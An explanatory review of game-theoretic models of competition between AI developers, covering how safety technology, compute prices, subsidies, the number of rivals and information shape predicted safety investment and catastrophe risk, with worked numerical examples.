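# Endogenous safety technology in game-theoretic models of AI competition: how it changes predicted safety investment

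## What these models contain and what "endogenous" means in them

Game-theoretic models of AI competition are small mathematical descriptions of rival developers who each want to build a powerful AI system first, or to sell the better one, and who share the damage if a system goes badly wrong. Economists and political scientists use them to work out how much a developer will spend on safety when a rival is close behind, and how a tax, a subsidy or an agreement would change that. Every such model contains a safety technology, the methods that determine how much risk comes with a given level of performance. This technology is exogenous if the modeller fixes it before the players choose anything, and endogenous if the players' choices determine it within the model. Papers also use "endogenous" for several other things, so this section first describes the parts of a model.

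### The parts of a model

Suppose two courier firms deliver by bicycle in the same town. Faster riders win more customers but have more accidents, and the council has announced that it will ban courier bikes after one serious accident, whichever firm is to blame. Each owner decides how fast the firm's riders go. An owner who slows them down loses customers to the other firm, while both firms benefit from the lower chance of a ban. So each owner is tempted to set a somewhat faster speed than the two would agree on in a contract.

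The owners are the players, which in AI models are firms, laboratories or states. The town's business is the prize, and the ban is the disaster, an event that destroys the prize for everyone and may cause them further losses. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. It need not be good for anyone. Both owners may think the riders go too fast, but neither can gain by slowing down first.

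A model also needs a rule that turns performance into a chance of winning, and economists call a rivalry with such a rule a contest. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use a very simple one. If $p_i$ is firm $i$'s performance, its chance of winning is

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

so a firm with performance 3 against a rival with performance 1 wins three times in four. They express safety as odds. A firm with safety level $s$ avoids causing a disaster with probability $s/(1+s)$, and in their base case the firms' probabilities multiply. Two firms with $s = 4$ are each 80 percent safe, and the pair gets through without a disaster 64 percent of the time. A firm's payoff is then the chance that it wins and no disaster happens, minus the expected cost of a disaster, minus the bill for the computing power it bought.

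The last part is the safety-performance trade-off, a curve showing the most performance a firm can have at each level of safety. For the couriers, the brakes, the tyres and the state of the roads determine the curve, and the owner picks a point on it. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive version of a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors, describes how a breakthrough by safety researchers can move the curve, making systems safer at any given level of performance. The breakthrough comes from outside the competition, and no firm in the model pays for it.

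### From patent races to AI races

Much of this modelling comes from the economics of patents. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models firms that pay for research up front in the hope of being first to an invention with a known reward. Each firm spends less as the number of rivals grows, though still more than would be best for society. A reply with the same main title (Lee and Wilde, 1980) instead treats research as a running cost that firms pay until one of them wins, and finds that each firm spends more as the number of rivals grows. In both models, an extra rival lowers the chance that a firm's research pays off. When research is a running cost, the extra rival also shortens the time over which the firm pays, and a firm that may not get another chance later spends more now. *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) finds that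 competition in research can push innovation beyond the socially optimal level.

These early models did not include disasters. In most of them, as Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues pointed out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a firm's past research had no effect on its current chance of discovery, so no firm could ever pull ahead. Their own model gave each firm a stock of experience that raised its chance of discovery at every later date. Some AI models now similarly treat safety knowledge as a stock that lowers the chance of disaster.

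AI race models from the 2010s onward added the possibility of a disaster. In the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each team trades speed for safety at a fixed rate. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends that model. Later papers varied other parts of the model. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changed what rivals know about each other's capabilities. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), risk is a known function of how advanced the technology is, and two firms choose only when to stop. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lets firms choose when to deploy a system that has a given chance of being unsafe. A firm that waits can test its system first, which gives it information about the danger but does not reduce it.

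Jensen and colleagues remarked that earlier AI race models take capabilities as "exogenously endowed by nature", whereas real developers have to buy theirs. In Jensen and colleagues' model, firms buy computing power (compute) and turn it into performance. The remark applies equally to safety methods, which most of these models, including Jensen and colleagues' own, also take as given.

### Four things that papers call endogenous

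The courier firms can illustrate all four.

1. **Chosen effort.** The owner decides how fast the riders go on the bikes they have.
2. **Bought inputs.** The owner hires riders and mechanics, and gets speed from the riders and safety from the mechanics at fixed rates.
3. **Research that moves the trade-off.** The owner pays an engineer to design better brakes, after which every speed is safer than it was.
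4. **A stock of safety knowledge.** The firm keeps a map of dangerous junctions, which grows every month and protects every later ride.

Only the brake research and the map change the safety technology, and they make it endogenous only if the firms control them.

The most common endogenous quantity is the safety effort each player chooses. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), each of two players picks a safety policy $s$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is a moratorium, and the paper sets $s$ at 0.85 for a player that races. A winner with policy $s$ avoids catastrophe with probability $s$. A racer gains a speed advantage over a pausing rival in proportion to $1-s$, the safety it gave up. The paper correctly describes the probability of a safe outcome as "endogenous to the strategy", since the players' choices determine it, but the modeller fixes how much speed a player gains for a given reduction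 in safety.

Jensen and colleagues supply the clearest case of bought inputs. A firm buys compute at a market price and splits it into an amount $X_p$ for performance and an amount $X_s$ for safety:

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the returns to each kind of compute. When $\theta$ is positive, the term $p^{-\theta}$ makes a more capable system harder to make safe. The firm now pays to produce both safety and performance, and the price of compute affects how much of each it produces. But $A$, the amount of safety that a given quantity of compute yields, is a constant. Firms in this model can disagree about how large $A$ is, but none of them can raise it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) has the same structure in another setting. A general-purpose developer first invests in a technology's attributes,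 specialists then build on the result, and the modeller supplies the cost schedule for each attribute.

To get research that moves the trade-off, one would let $A$ depend on what firms spend on research. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sketches a step of this kind. In its main model safety improves with time at a learning rate $\lambda$, which is exogenous and the same for everyone. The proposed extension lets player $i$ choose an investment $k_i$ in safety research, so that the safety term after a time $\tau$ becomes

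$$\pi = 1 - e^{-\lambda(k_i)\tau}$$

with $\lambda$ rising in $k_i$ at a diminishing rate. To put invented numbers on it: with $\lambda$ at 0.1 a year, five years of waiting bring the term to 0.39, and with $\lambda$ at 0.2 the same five years bring it to 0.63. The player gets more safety for the same delay.

Research differs from bought inputs because its results can be reused and copied. A brake design works at every speed and on every bike, it still works next year, and the other firm can copy it. The safety compute in Jensen and colleagues' model has none of these properties, because the firm uses it up in making one system safe. Reuse changes what a firm gains from paying for research, and copying (which economists call spillovers) changes what its rival gains. For a single firm that builds a single system once, research spending is roughly just one more input.

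*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes time explicitly by modeling safety knowledge as a stock that research adds to. It follows one laboratory through a "takeoff period", the stretch between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The model represents danger as a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per month given that none has happened yet. A stock of size $S$ multiplies every later hazard by $e^{-S}$. A regulator chooses how fast the stock grows by dividing up the laboratory's compute. The model has a deadline instead of a rival, so there is no game between firms.

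Gan's companion paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three competing laboratories that each choose only the share of compute that goes to capability research, while the safety share stays at 5 percent. In the calibration, a year of safety research at that share cuts every later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been. No laboratory can speed up this learning, but one that slows its capability research reaches each level of capability later and with more safety knowledge. The stock of safety knowledge is therefore exogenous at a given date, but at a given level of capability it depends partly on the laboratories' choices. Calling it simply endogenous or exogenous would be misleading without that qualification.

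Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) treats safety technology as exogenous. Two firms choose how fast to advance, and danger begins once the leader's capability passes a safety threshold, which rises at a constant rate that neither firm can affect. The paper's term "endogenous restraint" refers to the firms' own choice to hold back.

Two papers can therefore both describe risk as endogenous but imply different effects from a grant for safety research. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the model has no variable that a grant could change, so a player that races at 0.85 and wins is 85 percent safe however much money it has. In the proposed extension of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a grant that increases research spending raises the learning rate, which increases the safety gained from any given delay. To classify a new model, a reader can write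 down the trade-off curve as it stands before anyone moves, then check whether any player's choice can shift it, now or later.

### Safety investment and risk

Safety investment is the money, computing power or time that a firm spends to lower risk. Risk is what remains after everyone has chosen. In the equations of Jensen and colleagues, a firm can invest more in safety and still become riskier, although arguments about AI policy often assume that more safety investment means less risk. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\theta = 1$, a firm at $s = 4$ has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If it doubles both its safety compute and its performance, the extra compute multiplies $s$ by about 1.41 and the extra performance halves it. As a result, $s$ falls to about 2.83, and the firm's chance of causing a disaster rises to 26 percent.

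Better safety methods can also fail to make AI systems safer, even when spending doesn't change. Modeling Cooperation attributes this to risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety method has made each unit of activity safer. Seatbelts and bicycle helmets may lead people to take slightly more risk, but they usually keep most of their benefit. Competing firms, however, may use the whole safety gain to increase performance, leaving the systems they deploy as dangerous as before.

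In Gan's racing model, three laboratories face a 75 percent probability of catastrophe over the takeoff period, a figure taken from a published scenario rather than estimated. Forcing every laboratory to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute lowers the probability to 53.6 percent. A rule on the capability-research share, applied to every laboratory, lowers it to 4.1 percent with the safety share still at 5 percent, because it lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 69 months and so gives knowledge more time to build up. Ranking the two policies by safety share alone would therefore put the less effective one first.

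In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level.

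"Risk" also needs a stated base. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors report the risk of doom conditional on AGI, Gan reports the probability of catastrophe over the whole takeoff period, and a hazard rate is a chance per month. One of these measures can rise while another stays constant. A constant hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to a 16 percent chance of disaster over 18 months and 50 percent over 69 months, so a slower race with the same monthly hazard is more dangerous. Slowing down lowers the total risk only if the monthly hazard falls enough to offset the longer exposure, which in Gan's model depends mainly on how fast safety knowledge grows.

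## Start with a model in which the safety technology is fixed

Two firms race to build the same AI system. Each picks a performance level $p$, and firm $i$ wins with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$, the contest rule that Jensen and colleagues also use. If firm $i$ wins, it causes a disaster with probability $p_i/A$. A firm earns 1 if it wins without causing a disaster and 0 otherwise. The constant $A$ represents the safety technology. A larger $A$ means less risk at every performance level, and at $p = A$ a win always ends in disaster. This example is an illustration simple enough to solve by hand, and its numbers don't describe any real firm.

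### Solving the two-firm example

Firm $i$'s expected payoff is its chance of winning times the chance that its win is safe:

$$u_i = \frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}\left(1-\frac{p_i}{A}\right)$$

Suppose $A$ is 30 and both firms start at a speed of 5. Each wins half the time, and 83 percent of its wins are safe, so its expected payoff is 0.42. If one firm speeds up to 10, it wins two times in three, two thirds of its wins are safe, and its expected payoff rises to 0.44. The other firm now has a reason to speed up too. They stop when both are at 10. Each firm's expected payoff is then only 0.33, but a firm that moves alone to 8 or 12 does slightly worse.

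The general solution comes from comparing percentages. When the firms are level, adding 1 percent to performance raises a firm's chance of winning by about half a percent. It also lowers the chance that a win is safe, by $(p/A)/(1-p/A)$ percent. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

$$\frac{p/A}{1-p/A} = \frac{1}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{A}{3}$$

The risk of disaster is therefore 1/3. It does not depend on $A$, a fact that matters as soon as safety methods can improve.

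With $n$ identical firms, the half becomes $(n-1)/n$, because a firm with a small share of the prize can take more from the others. The risk is then

$$\frac{p}{A} = \frac{n-1}{2n-1}$$

which is 33 percent for two firms, 40 percent for three and 47 percent for ten, and never reaches 50 percent. Nobody spends money in this example, so the nearest thing to safety investment is the performance that a firm gives up. That is 67 percent of $A$ with two firms, 60 percent with three and 53 percent with ten. While $A$ stays fixed, this figure and the risk always add up to 100 percent, so either one is enough to predict the other.

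A sharper contest, in which a small lead counts for more, increases the risk. Economists often model this by raising each firm's performance to a power $\alpha$ before comparing the firms, with a higher $\alpha$ making the contest sharper. Fudenberg and Koh trace this family of rules to Tullock (1980) and Skaperdas (1996). The half in the two-firm condition becomes $\alpha/2$, so the risk rises to 50 percent at $\alpha = 2$ and to 67 percent at $\alpha = 4$.

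### What the example leaves out

The most serious limit is that performance only affects which firm wins the prize, not its size. If both firms could sign a contract, they would set performance close to zero, split the prize at almost no risk and expect 0.5 each. A single firm would also set performance close to zero. The assumptions therefore guarantee that all of the risk in the example comes from rivalry, so this result is not evidence about AI firms.

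The results change if the prize equals the winner's performance, so that a better system is worth more. A firm without a rival then accepts a 50 percent risk because it wants the bigger prize, and adding a second firm raises the risk to 60 percent. Rivalry accounts for 10 percentage points of that risk, so a contract between the two firms would leave most of it in place.

The example also assumes that the firms are equally capable, that each knows everything about the other, and that losing is exactly as bad as a disaster. The papers below relax one or two of these assumptions at a time, but players still cannot change the safety technology.

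### When capability depends on luck

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each of $n$ teams has a random capability $c$, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and $\mu$. Each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest score, $c - s$, builds its AI first. Only the winner can cause a disaster, which happens with probability $1-s$. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. At $e = 1$, a team regards losing as no better than a disaster, as in the two-firm example.

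The safety technology is fixed in this model because each unit of safety always lowers a team's score by one unit. A team gains little by reducing safety when $\mu$ is large, since differences in capability usually decide the race, but it can easily overtake a more capable team this way when $\mu$ is small.

The model's best-known result concerns information, and each case has its own logic.

- **Nobody knows any capability, even their own.** If a team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. The cost is an extra risk of $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of cases in which it would have won anyway. These balance at $s = \mu/(en)$.
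- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability $x$ chooses $s = x/(en-e+1)$, up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams gamble and strong ones are careful.
- **Everyone knows everything.** The leader's safety depends on its lead $\Delta$ over the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety $\Delta$ below the leader's, which would give it $s-\Delta$. Accepting defeat gives it $(1-e)s$. The highest safety level at which the second team still accepts defeat is $s = \Delta/e$, so the leader chooses that, or 1 if its lead is larger than $e$.

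With two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e = 1$, $\mu = 1.5$ | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| $e = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.5$ | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, complete ignorance is always safest, but when enmity and $\mu$ are both low, teams that know each other's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. The formulas therefore only partly support their summary that more knowledge brings more danger.

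Emery-Xu and colleagues narrow the claim further. In the Armstrong model, the higher score always wins. They add luck, so that a lead of size $d$ multiplies a state's odds of winning by $e^{md}$ (where $e$ is the mathematical constant), and they call $m$ the decisiveness of the race. As $m$ grows without limit, the strategies approach those in the Armstrong model. In their main numerical case, which has high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when $m$ is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of learning that a rival is far away outweighs the harm of learning that it is close. At $m = 6$, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time, where full safety would lower its score by 1.

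They illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed that the Soviet satellite programme was further along than Washington had thought, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. In the missile race, the United States could not see Soviet capabilities, wrongly believed that it was far behind, and built up quickly. These cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but they don't test it, because the authors chose one case for each combination in their theory.

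Policy could change enmity more directly than any other quantity in this model. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, a promise by each firm to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. If the winner gives away a share of the prize, losing becomes less bad relative to winning, and the firms behave as if enmity were lower. Suppose all firms pledge half of the prize and regard a donation as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Enmity of 1 then has the same effect as enmity of 0.625, and in the table's first setting the risk with full information falls from 52 to 36 percent. Safety rises even though the firms' budgets and safety methods stay the same.

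Adding teams usually raises the risk in this model. With $e = 1$, $\mu = 1.5$ and no information, the risk is 25 percent for two teams, 50 percent for three and 70 percent for five. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and $\mu$ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 5$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

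### Splitting scarce resources between speed and safety

In the models so far, safety reduces performance but uses no resources. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, firms must divide scarce resources between speed and safety, so investing in safety delays the arrival of AGI.

Fragmentation, meaning a larger number of firms, makes this race faster and more dangerous. The industry has a fixed pool of resources, and when more firms share it, a larger part goes to speed. Safety investment therefore falls and risk rises, as most people would expect.

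The model also has a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets, AGI has negative expected value for the firms, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains why in an article by her school, UChicago Harris (2026). A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so a firm that expects its rivals to continue may as well compete and hope to win.

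The effect of giving each firm more resources reverses at the same critical number of firms. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because developers can invest more in both safety and capability, but they raise the risk when there are many. A plausible reason is that a firm that expects to gain from AGI wants to protect that gain, so it spends enough of the extra money on safety to outweigh the added speed. A firm that races only because the others do has much less reason to spend on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a market of two or three developers and help in a crowded one. The result doesn't establish which case applies to today's industry, since that depends on how firms value AGI and how likely they think disaster is.

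According to UChicago Harris, the model also implies that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to a slower and safer course, because its rivals then slow down as well. The same is true in the two-firm example. If one firm can bind itself to a performance level before its rival chooses, its best choice is about $0.28A$ instead of $0.33A$, and the rival responds with about $0.32A$. The committed firm's expected payoff rises from 0.333 to 0.337, its rival's is 0.362, and the risk falls from 33 to 30 percent.

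That gain is tiny, and rivals don't slow down in every model. In Gan's racing model, if one laboratory slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too when the prize is large relative to what every surviving laboratory keeps, and speed up when it is small. With the values Gan uses for three laboratories, the rivals' speed doesn't change.

### When the least careful player sets the risk

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a nearly opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. Each of $N$ players decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. If any player goes past a critical level, which nobody knows in advance, everyone suffers a catastrophe, so the risk depends only on the least careful player. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize, and a player with looser restrictions has a better chance of winning it.

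A player that is more careful than its least careful rival gains nothing from the extra care, because it could loosen its restrictions to that rival's level and win more often without adding risk. All players therefore end up at the same level of caution, even if some value winning much less than others. The player who values the prize most sets that level, because it has the strongest reason to loosen its restrictions further.

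A catastrophe costs each player 1, and winning is worth $\pi$. Polborn measures danger by the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls when a player loosens its restrictions by 1 percent. In the safest equilibrium short of complete recklessness, this elasticity equals

$$\frac{(N-1)\,\pi\,\alpha}{N(N+\pi)}$$

where $\alpha$ is again the sharpness of the contest. Take a prize worth half as much as a catastrophe costs, so $\pi = 0.5$, and set $\alpha = 1$. With two players the expression is $0.5/(2 \times 2.5) = 0.100$. It is 0.095 with three players and 0.083 with four. If risk rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen, as in Polborn's own numerical example, these values correspond to a 9.1, 8.7 and 7.7 percent chance of catastrophe. Two rivals are the worst case.

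A player who loosens its restrictions adds the same danger to its own life however many rivals it has, but its chance of overtaking all of them shrinks as their number grows. Polborn proves that two rivals are the worst case whenever $\pi$ is at most 1. A player with $\pi = 1$ would give up a safe life without the prize for a coin toss between the prize and catastrophe. Few people would take that bet if the catastrophe were human extinction. Polborn also applies the model to milder disasters, such as AI replacing most jobs very quickly, where a winner's gain could well exceed its loss. With $\pi = 10$, the formula gives four rivals as the worst case.

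Even players who care little about winning can be very reckless in this model. With $\pi = 0.1$ and two players, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7 percent at $\alpha = 3$ and 42 percent at $\alpha = 30$. Complete recklessness is also always an equilibrium, whatever the number of players, because one player's restraint achieves nothing if the others show none. Polborn's comparison between two rivals and more than two assumes that the players coordinate on the best equilibrium. He argues that they would if they moved one after another and could see each other's choices.

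### Why the papers disagree about the number of rivals

Polborn's straight-line example at $\alpha = 1$ is very close to the two-firm example. Both use the same contest and the same rising risk. Two things differ: a catastrophe in Polborn's model is worse than losing, and any player can cause it. If only the second of these assumptions changes while $\pi$ stays at 0.5, the total risk of catastrophe becomes:

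| Who can cause the catastrophe | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner | 14.3% | 18.2% | 20.0% |
| The least careful player, for everyone (Polborn) | 9.1% | 8.7% | 7.7% |
| Every player, independently | 17.4% | 23.9% | 27.4% |

When only the winner can cause a catastrophe, a player who takes more risk does harm only if it wins. With more rivals, each player wins less often, so both the danger and the benefit of its taking more risk shrink, and everyone is less careful. Under Polborn's rule, the danger a player adds by taking more risk does not shrink as the number of rivals grows.

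When every player can cause a catastrophe independently, each chooses the same safety level as under Polborn's rule. With four players, each has a 7.7 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, down from 9.1 percent with two. But the total risk rises because there are more players who could cause one. Someone who looked only at each developer's safety effort would wrongly conclude that more competition reduces the total risk.

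Published models use all of these rules. Jensen and colleagues analyze the independent and winner-only rules. Emery-Xu and colleagues use another, in which the overall safety level is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. Averaging lets each state rely on the other's caution. With enmity at 0.9, equal weights and no information about capabilities, each state's safety level falls to 55 percent of what it would be if only the winner's safety counted.

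The right rule depends on how similar the developers' systems are. If they all use nearly the same methods, a level of capability that is safe for one is probably safe for all, and Polborn's rule fits. If the systems can fail for different reasons, the independent rule fits better. Real developers are probably somewhere in between, so we need evidence on how closely failures are linked before we can use these models to tell whether a third or fourth rival raises total risk.

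A further source of disagreement is what a new rival brings with it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, fragmentation divides a fixed industry pool among more firms. In Gan's model every laboratory has its own compute, so an extra laboratory adds to the total. The main version gives each laboratory an equal fraction of a fixed industry hazard, which means that an extra one changes only the incentive to race:

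| Laboratories | Compute going to capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The safety share is 5 percent in every row, so the whole increase in risk comes from speed.

Gan also considers laboratories that each carry a fixed hazard. A laboratory then accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough of the danger ahead. With Gan's parameter values, the required reduction is 7.5 percent a month with two laboratories, 8.3 percent with three, 8.0 percent with four and 7.5 percent with five. Adding a fourth and fifth laboratory therefore slightly weakens each laboratory's reason to race. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, because more laboratories are running dangerous systems.

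The two assumptions about resources suit different policy questions. A regulator deciding whether two AI companies may merge is dealing with existing chips and staff, which are close to a fixed pool. A government that funds a new national laboratory adds both resources and a player, which is closer to Gan's version. Even then, the number of players is not enough to predict the result. UChicago Harris reports that, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, a public project that prioritizes safety over speed could improve the outcome, partly because private firms would respond by taking more care.

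## Let firms react to cheaper computing and better safety methods

A firm may change how much it spends on safety in response to the price of computing power or someone else's discovery of a way to make AI systems safer, neither of which it controls. The safety technology is exogenous in both cases, because no firm in the model can bring about the discovery. How firms react determines how much of the expected benefit remains.

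### What dearer computing does

Jensen and colleagues built their model to study the price of compute, which each firm splits between performance ($X_p$) and safety ($X_s$):

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

One percent more performance compute raises performance by $\beta$ percent, so with $\beta = 0.5$ a firm has to quadruple its performance compute to double its performance. One percent more safety compute raises $s$, the odds of avoiding a disaster, by $\alpha$ percent, and one percent more performance lowers those odds by $\theta$ percent. $\theta$ can be negative, meaning that more performance raises the odds, for instance if a self-driving car has to be safe to sell at all. The power law for performance is based on many experiments on neural networks, but the evidence for the one on safety is much weaker.

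Their first result is that, with identical firms, a higher compute price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if $\theta > \alpha/\beta$. To see why, put the first equation into the second:

$$s = \frac{A}{B^{\theta}}\, X_s^{\alpha} X_p^{-\theta\beta}$$

If a firm halves both amounts of compute, $s$ changes by a factor of $2^{\theta\beta-\alpha}$. In the main case, $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, the threshold is $\theta = 1$, where $s$ stays the same. At $\theta = 2$, halving both raises $s$ by 41 percent, because the drop in capability raises $s$ by more than the drop in safety effort lowers it. At $\theta = 0.5$, halving both lowers $s$ by 16 percent.

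Firms don't have to cut both uses equally, so the argument also needs their choices. For two identical firms that can each cause a disaster independently, the conditions for an equilibrium are

$$rX_s = \alpha\sigma\,\frac{\tfrac12+d}{1+s}, \qquad rX_p = \beta\sigma\left[\frac14-\theta\,\frac{\tfrac12+d}{1+s}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the price of compute, $\sigma$ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster, and $d$ is each firm's loss from a disaster beyond the lost prize. The 1/4 is what a firm gains in winning chances from more performance, and the term after it is what the firm loses in safety. The price does not appear on the right-hand side of either equation, so at a given level of safety a firm spends the same money on each use whatever compute costs, and doubling the price halves the compute it buys for each. If $\theta = \alpha/\beta$, the halved amounts give the same level of safety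 as before, and nothing else has to change. They give more safety if $\theta$ is larger and less if it is smaller.

The table shows an example with $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and $d = 0$. In each row, $A$ is set so that both firms start 80 percent safe, which makes the starting risk 36 percent. Then the price of compute doubles.

| $\theta$ | Risk after the price doubles | Change in compute used for safety | Change in money spent on safety |
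|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | −48% | +5% |
| 1 | 36% | −50% | 0% |
| 2 | 34% | −52% | −3% |

After the price rise, safety compute falls by about half in every row, but risk rises in some rows and falls in others. The firms spend more money on safety where risk rises and less where it falls, because a firm that is already fairly safe gains less from further safety. Using safety budgets to judge how the price rise affects risk would therefore give the opposite of the correct answer.

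Jensen and colleagues reverse the condition in their introduction, where they write that a higher price helps when safety responds more strongly to safety spending than to performance spending. Their formal claim, scaling argument and plotted example all support $\theta > \alpha/\beta$ instead.

### Subsidizing one firm

A government or cloud provider could also give one firm cheaper compute than its rivals. If a disaster would harm the firms beyond the loss of the prize, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100 percent as the discount grows. With a large enough discount, the other firms can no longer compete, so the favoured firm can stop worrying about performance and spend its compute on safety. This result assumes that the size of the prize is fixed. A firm that wanted more performance for its own sake would keep pursuing it even without a rival.

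Unless $\theta$ is low, safety at first falls as one firm's compute gets cheaper, and recovers only once the discount is very large. Jensen and colleagues also modeled two firms, one twice as productive as the other at turning compute into performance, and tried halving the price of compute for one of them. With a moderately high $\theta$, helping the more productive firm is best, because a longer lead reduces the competitive pressure on it. With a very high $\theta$, subsidizing neither firm is best. With a low $\theta$ and independent risks, helping the weaker firm is better, because it would otherwise cut corners on safety to keep up.

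The least intuitive result is that a discount can do more for safety when it goes to the less careful firm. Suppose one firm expects to lose twice as much from a disaster as its rival does. If the careful firm gets the discount, it improves its performance, and the rival cuts safety to stay in the race. The careful firm's own safety spending may not make up for that cut. If the rival gets the discount instead, it gains a lead and feels less pressure, and the careful firm won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. In one of the paper's examples with independent risks, helping the less careful firm is better at every value of $\theta$ plotted. In another, with $A$ ten times as high and $B$ half as high, helping the careful firm is better once $\theta$ is high enough.

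"Careful" can also mean believing that safety is hard to achieve (a low $A$). The authors find that helping the careful firm is dependably safer in one case, when only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is almost free. If the two firms' beliefs are closer together, helping the overconfident firm can be safer. If each firm can cause a disaster independently, helping the careful firm is not dependably safer even when their beliefs are far apart.

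Jensen concludes in his summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising as a way to improve safety. He expects more from conditional discounts, such as cheaper compute for firms that pass a safety audit. That seems right given these results, since firms can spend the savings from an unconditional discount on performance as easily as on safety.

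### What the computer solutions leave unproved

Jensen and colleagues could not solve their model with a formula, so they used a program that starts from a guess, computes each firm's best reply to the other's last choice, and repeats until the choices stop changing. The result is an equilibrium, up to a small numerical error. The program might never stop, though in practice it usually does, and even then there may be other equilibria. Jensen and colleagues report that they rarely found more than one.

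A bigger gap is that they tested the general claims only at a finite set of parameter values, concentrating on those they found plausible, and accepted a claim if it held at all of them. There could be exceptions between those values or outside their range. The claim about careful firms is said to hold "regardless of all other parameter values", but it was shown only for the values tested. The model also doesn't let firms enter or leave the race, which matters most for very large subsidies.

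The price result has stronger support. The two equilibrium conditions above are enough to prove it for two identical firms with independent risks, $\alpha \le 0.5$ and $\theta \ge 0$, in any equilibrium where both firms choose the same positive amounts. The subsidy results, where the firms differ, have no comparable shortcut.

### A safety breakthrough from outside

If university researchers publish a better safety method, $A$ rises for every firm in Jensen and colleagues' model. In the middle row of the table, where $\theta = 1$ and the risk is 36 percent, doubling $A$ would cut the risk to 21 percent if the firms kept all their choices the same. In the new equilibrium the risk is 26 percent, because the firms spend 19 percent less on safety and 38 percent more on performance. These changes offset about a third of the gain. In Gan's racing model, faster racing alone offsets 26 to 34 percent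 of the gain from more productive safety research.

The cost of performance limits the firms' reaction. If performance compute were free, the left-hand side of the second equilibrium condition would be zero. With $d = 0$, the condition would then fix $s$ at $2\theta - 1$ regardless of $A$, so the firms' reaction would fully offset every safety improvement.

*Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*, a 2022 working paper by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe, studies this kind of reaction. The web app by Modeling Cooperation is based on it. In the paper's model, firms respond to a breakthrough by moving to a higher, riskier level of performance, and this risk compensation can cancel the breakthrough's whole benefit.

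This response stops at the performance boundary, the level beyond which extra performance is prohibitively expensive. Firms at the boundary don't raise performance any further, so any further safety improvement lowers risk. In the web app's plots, small improvements have no effect on total safety, which starts to rise only when safety is cheap enough for the firms to reach the boundary. Safety research may therefore help most when firms care little about safety, since such firms are already at the boundary.

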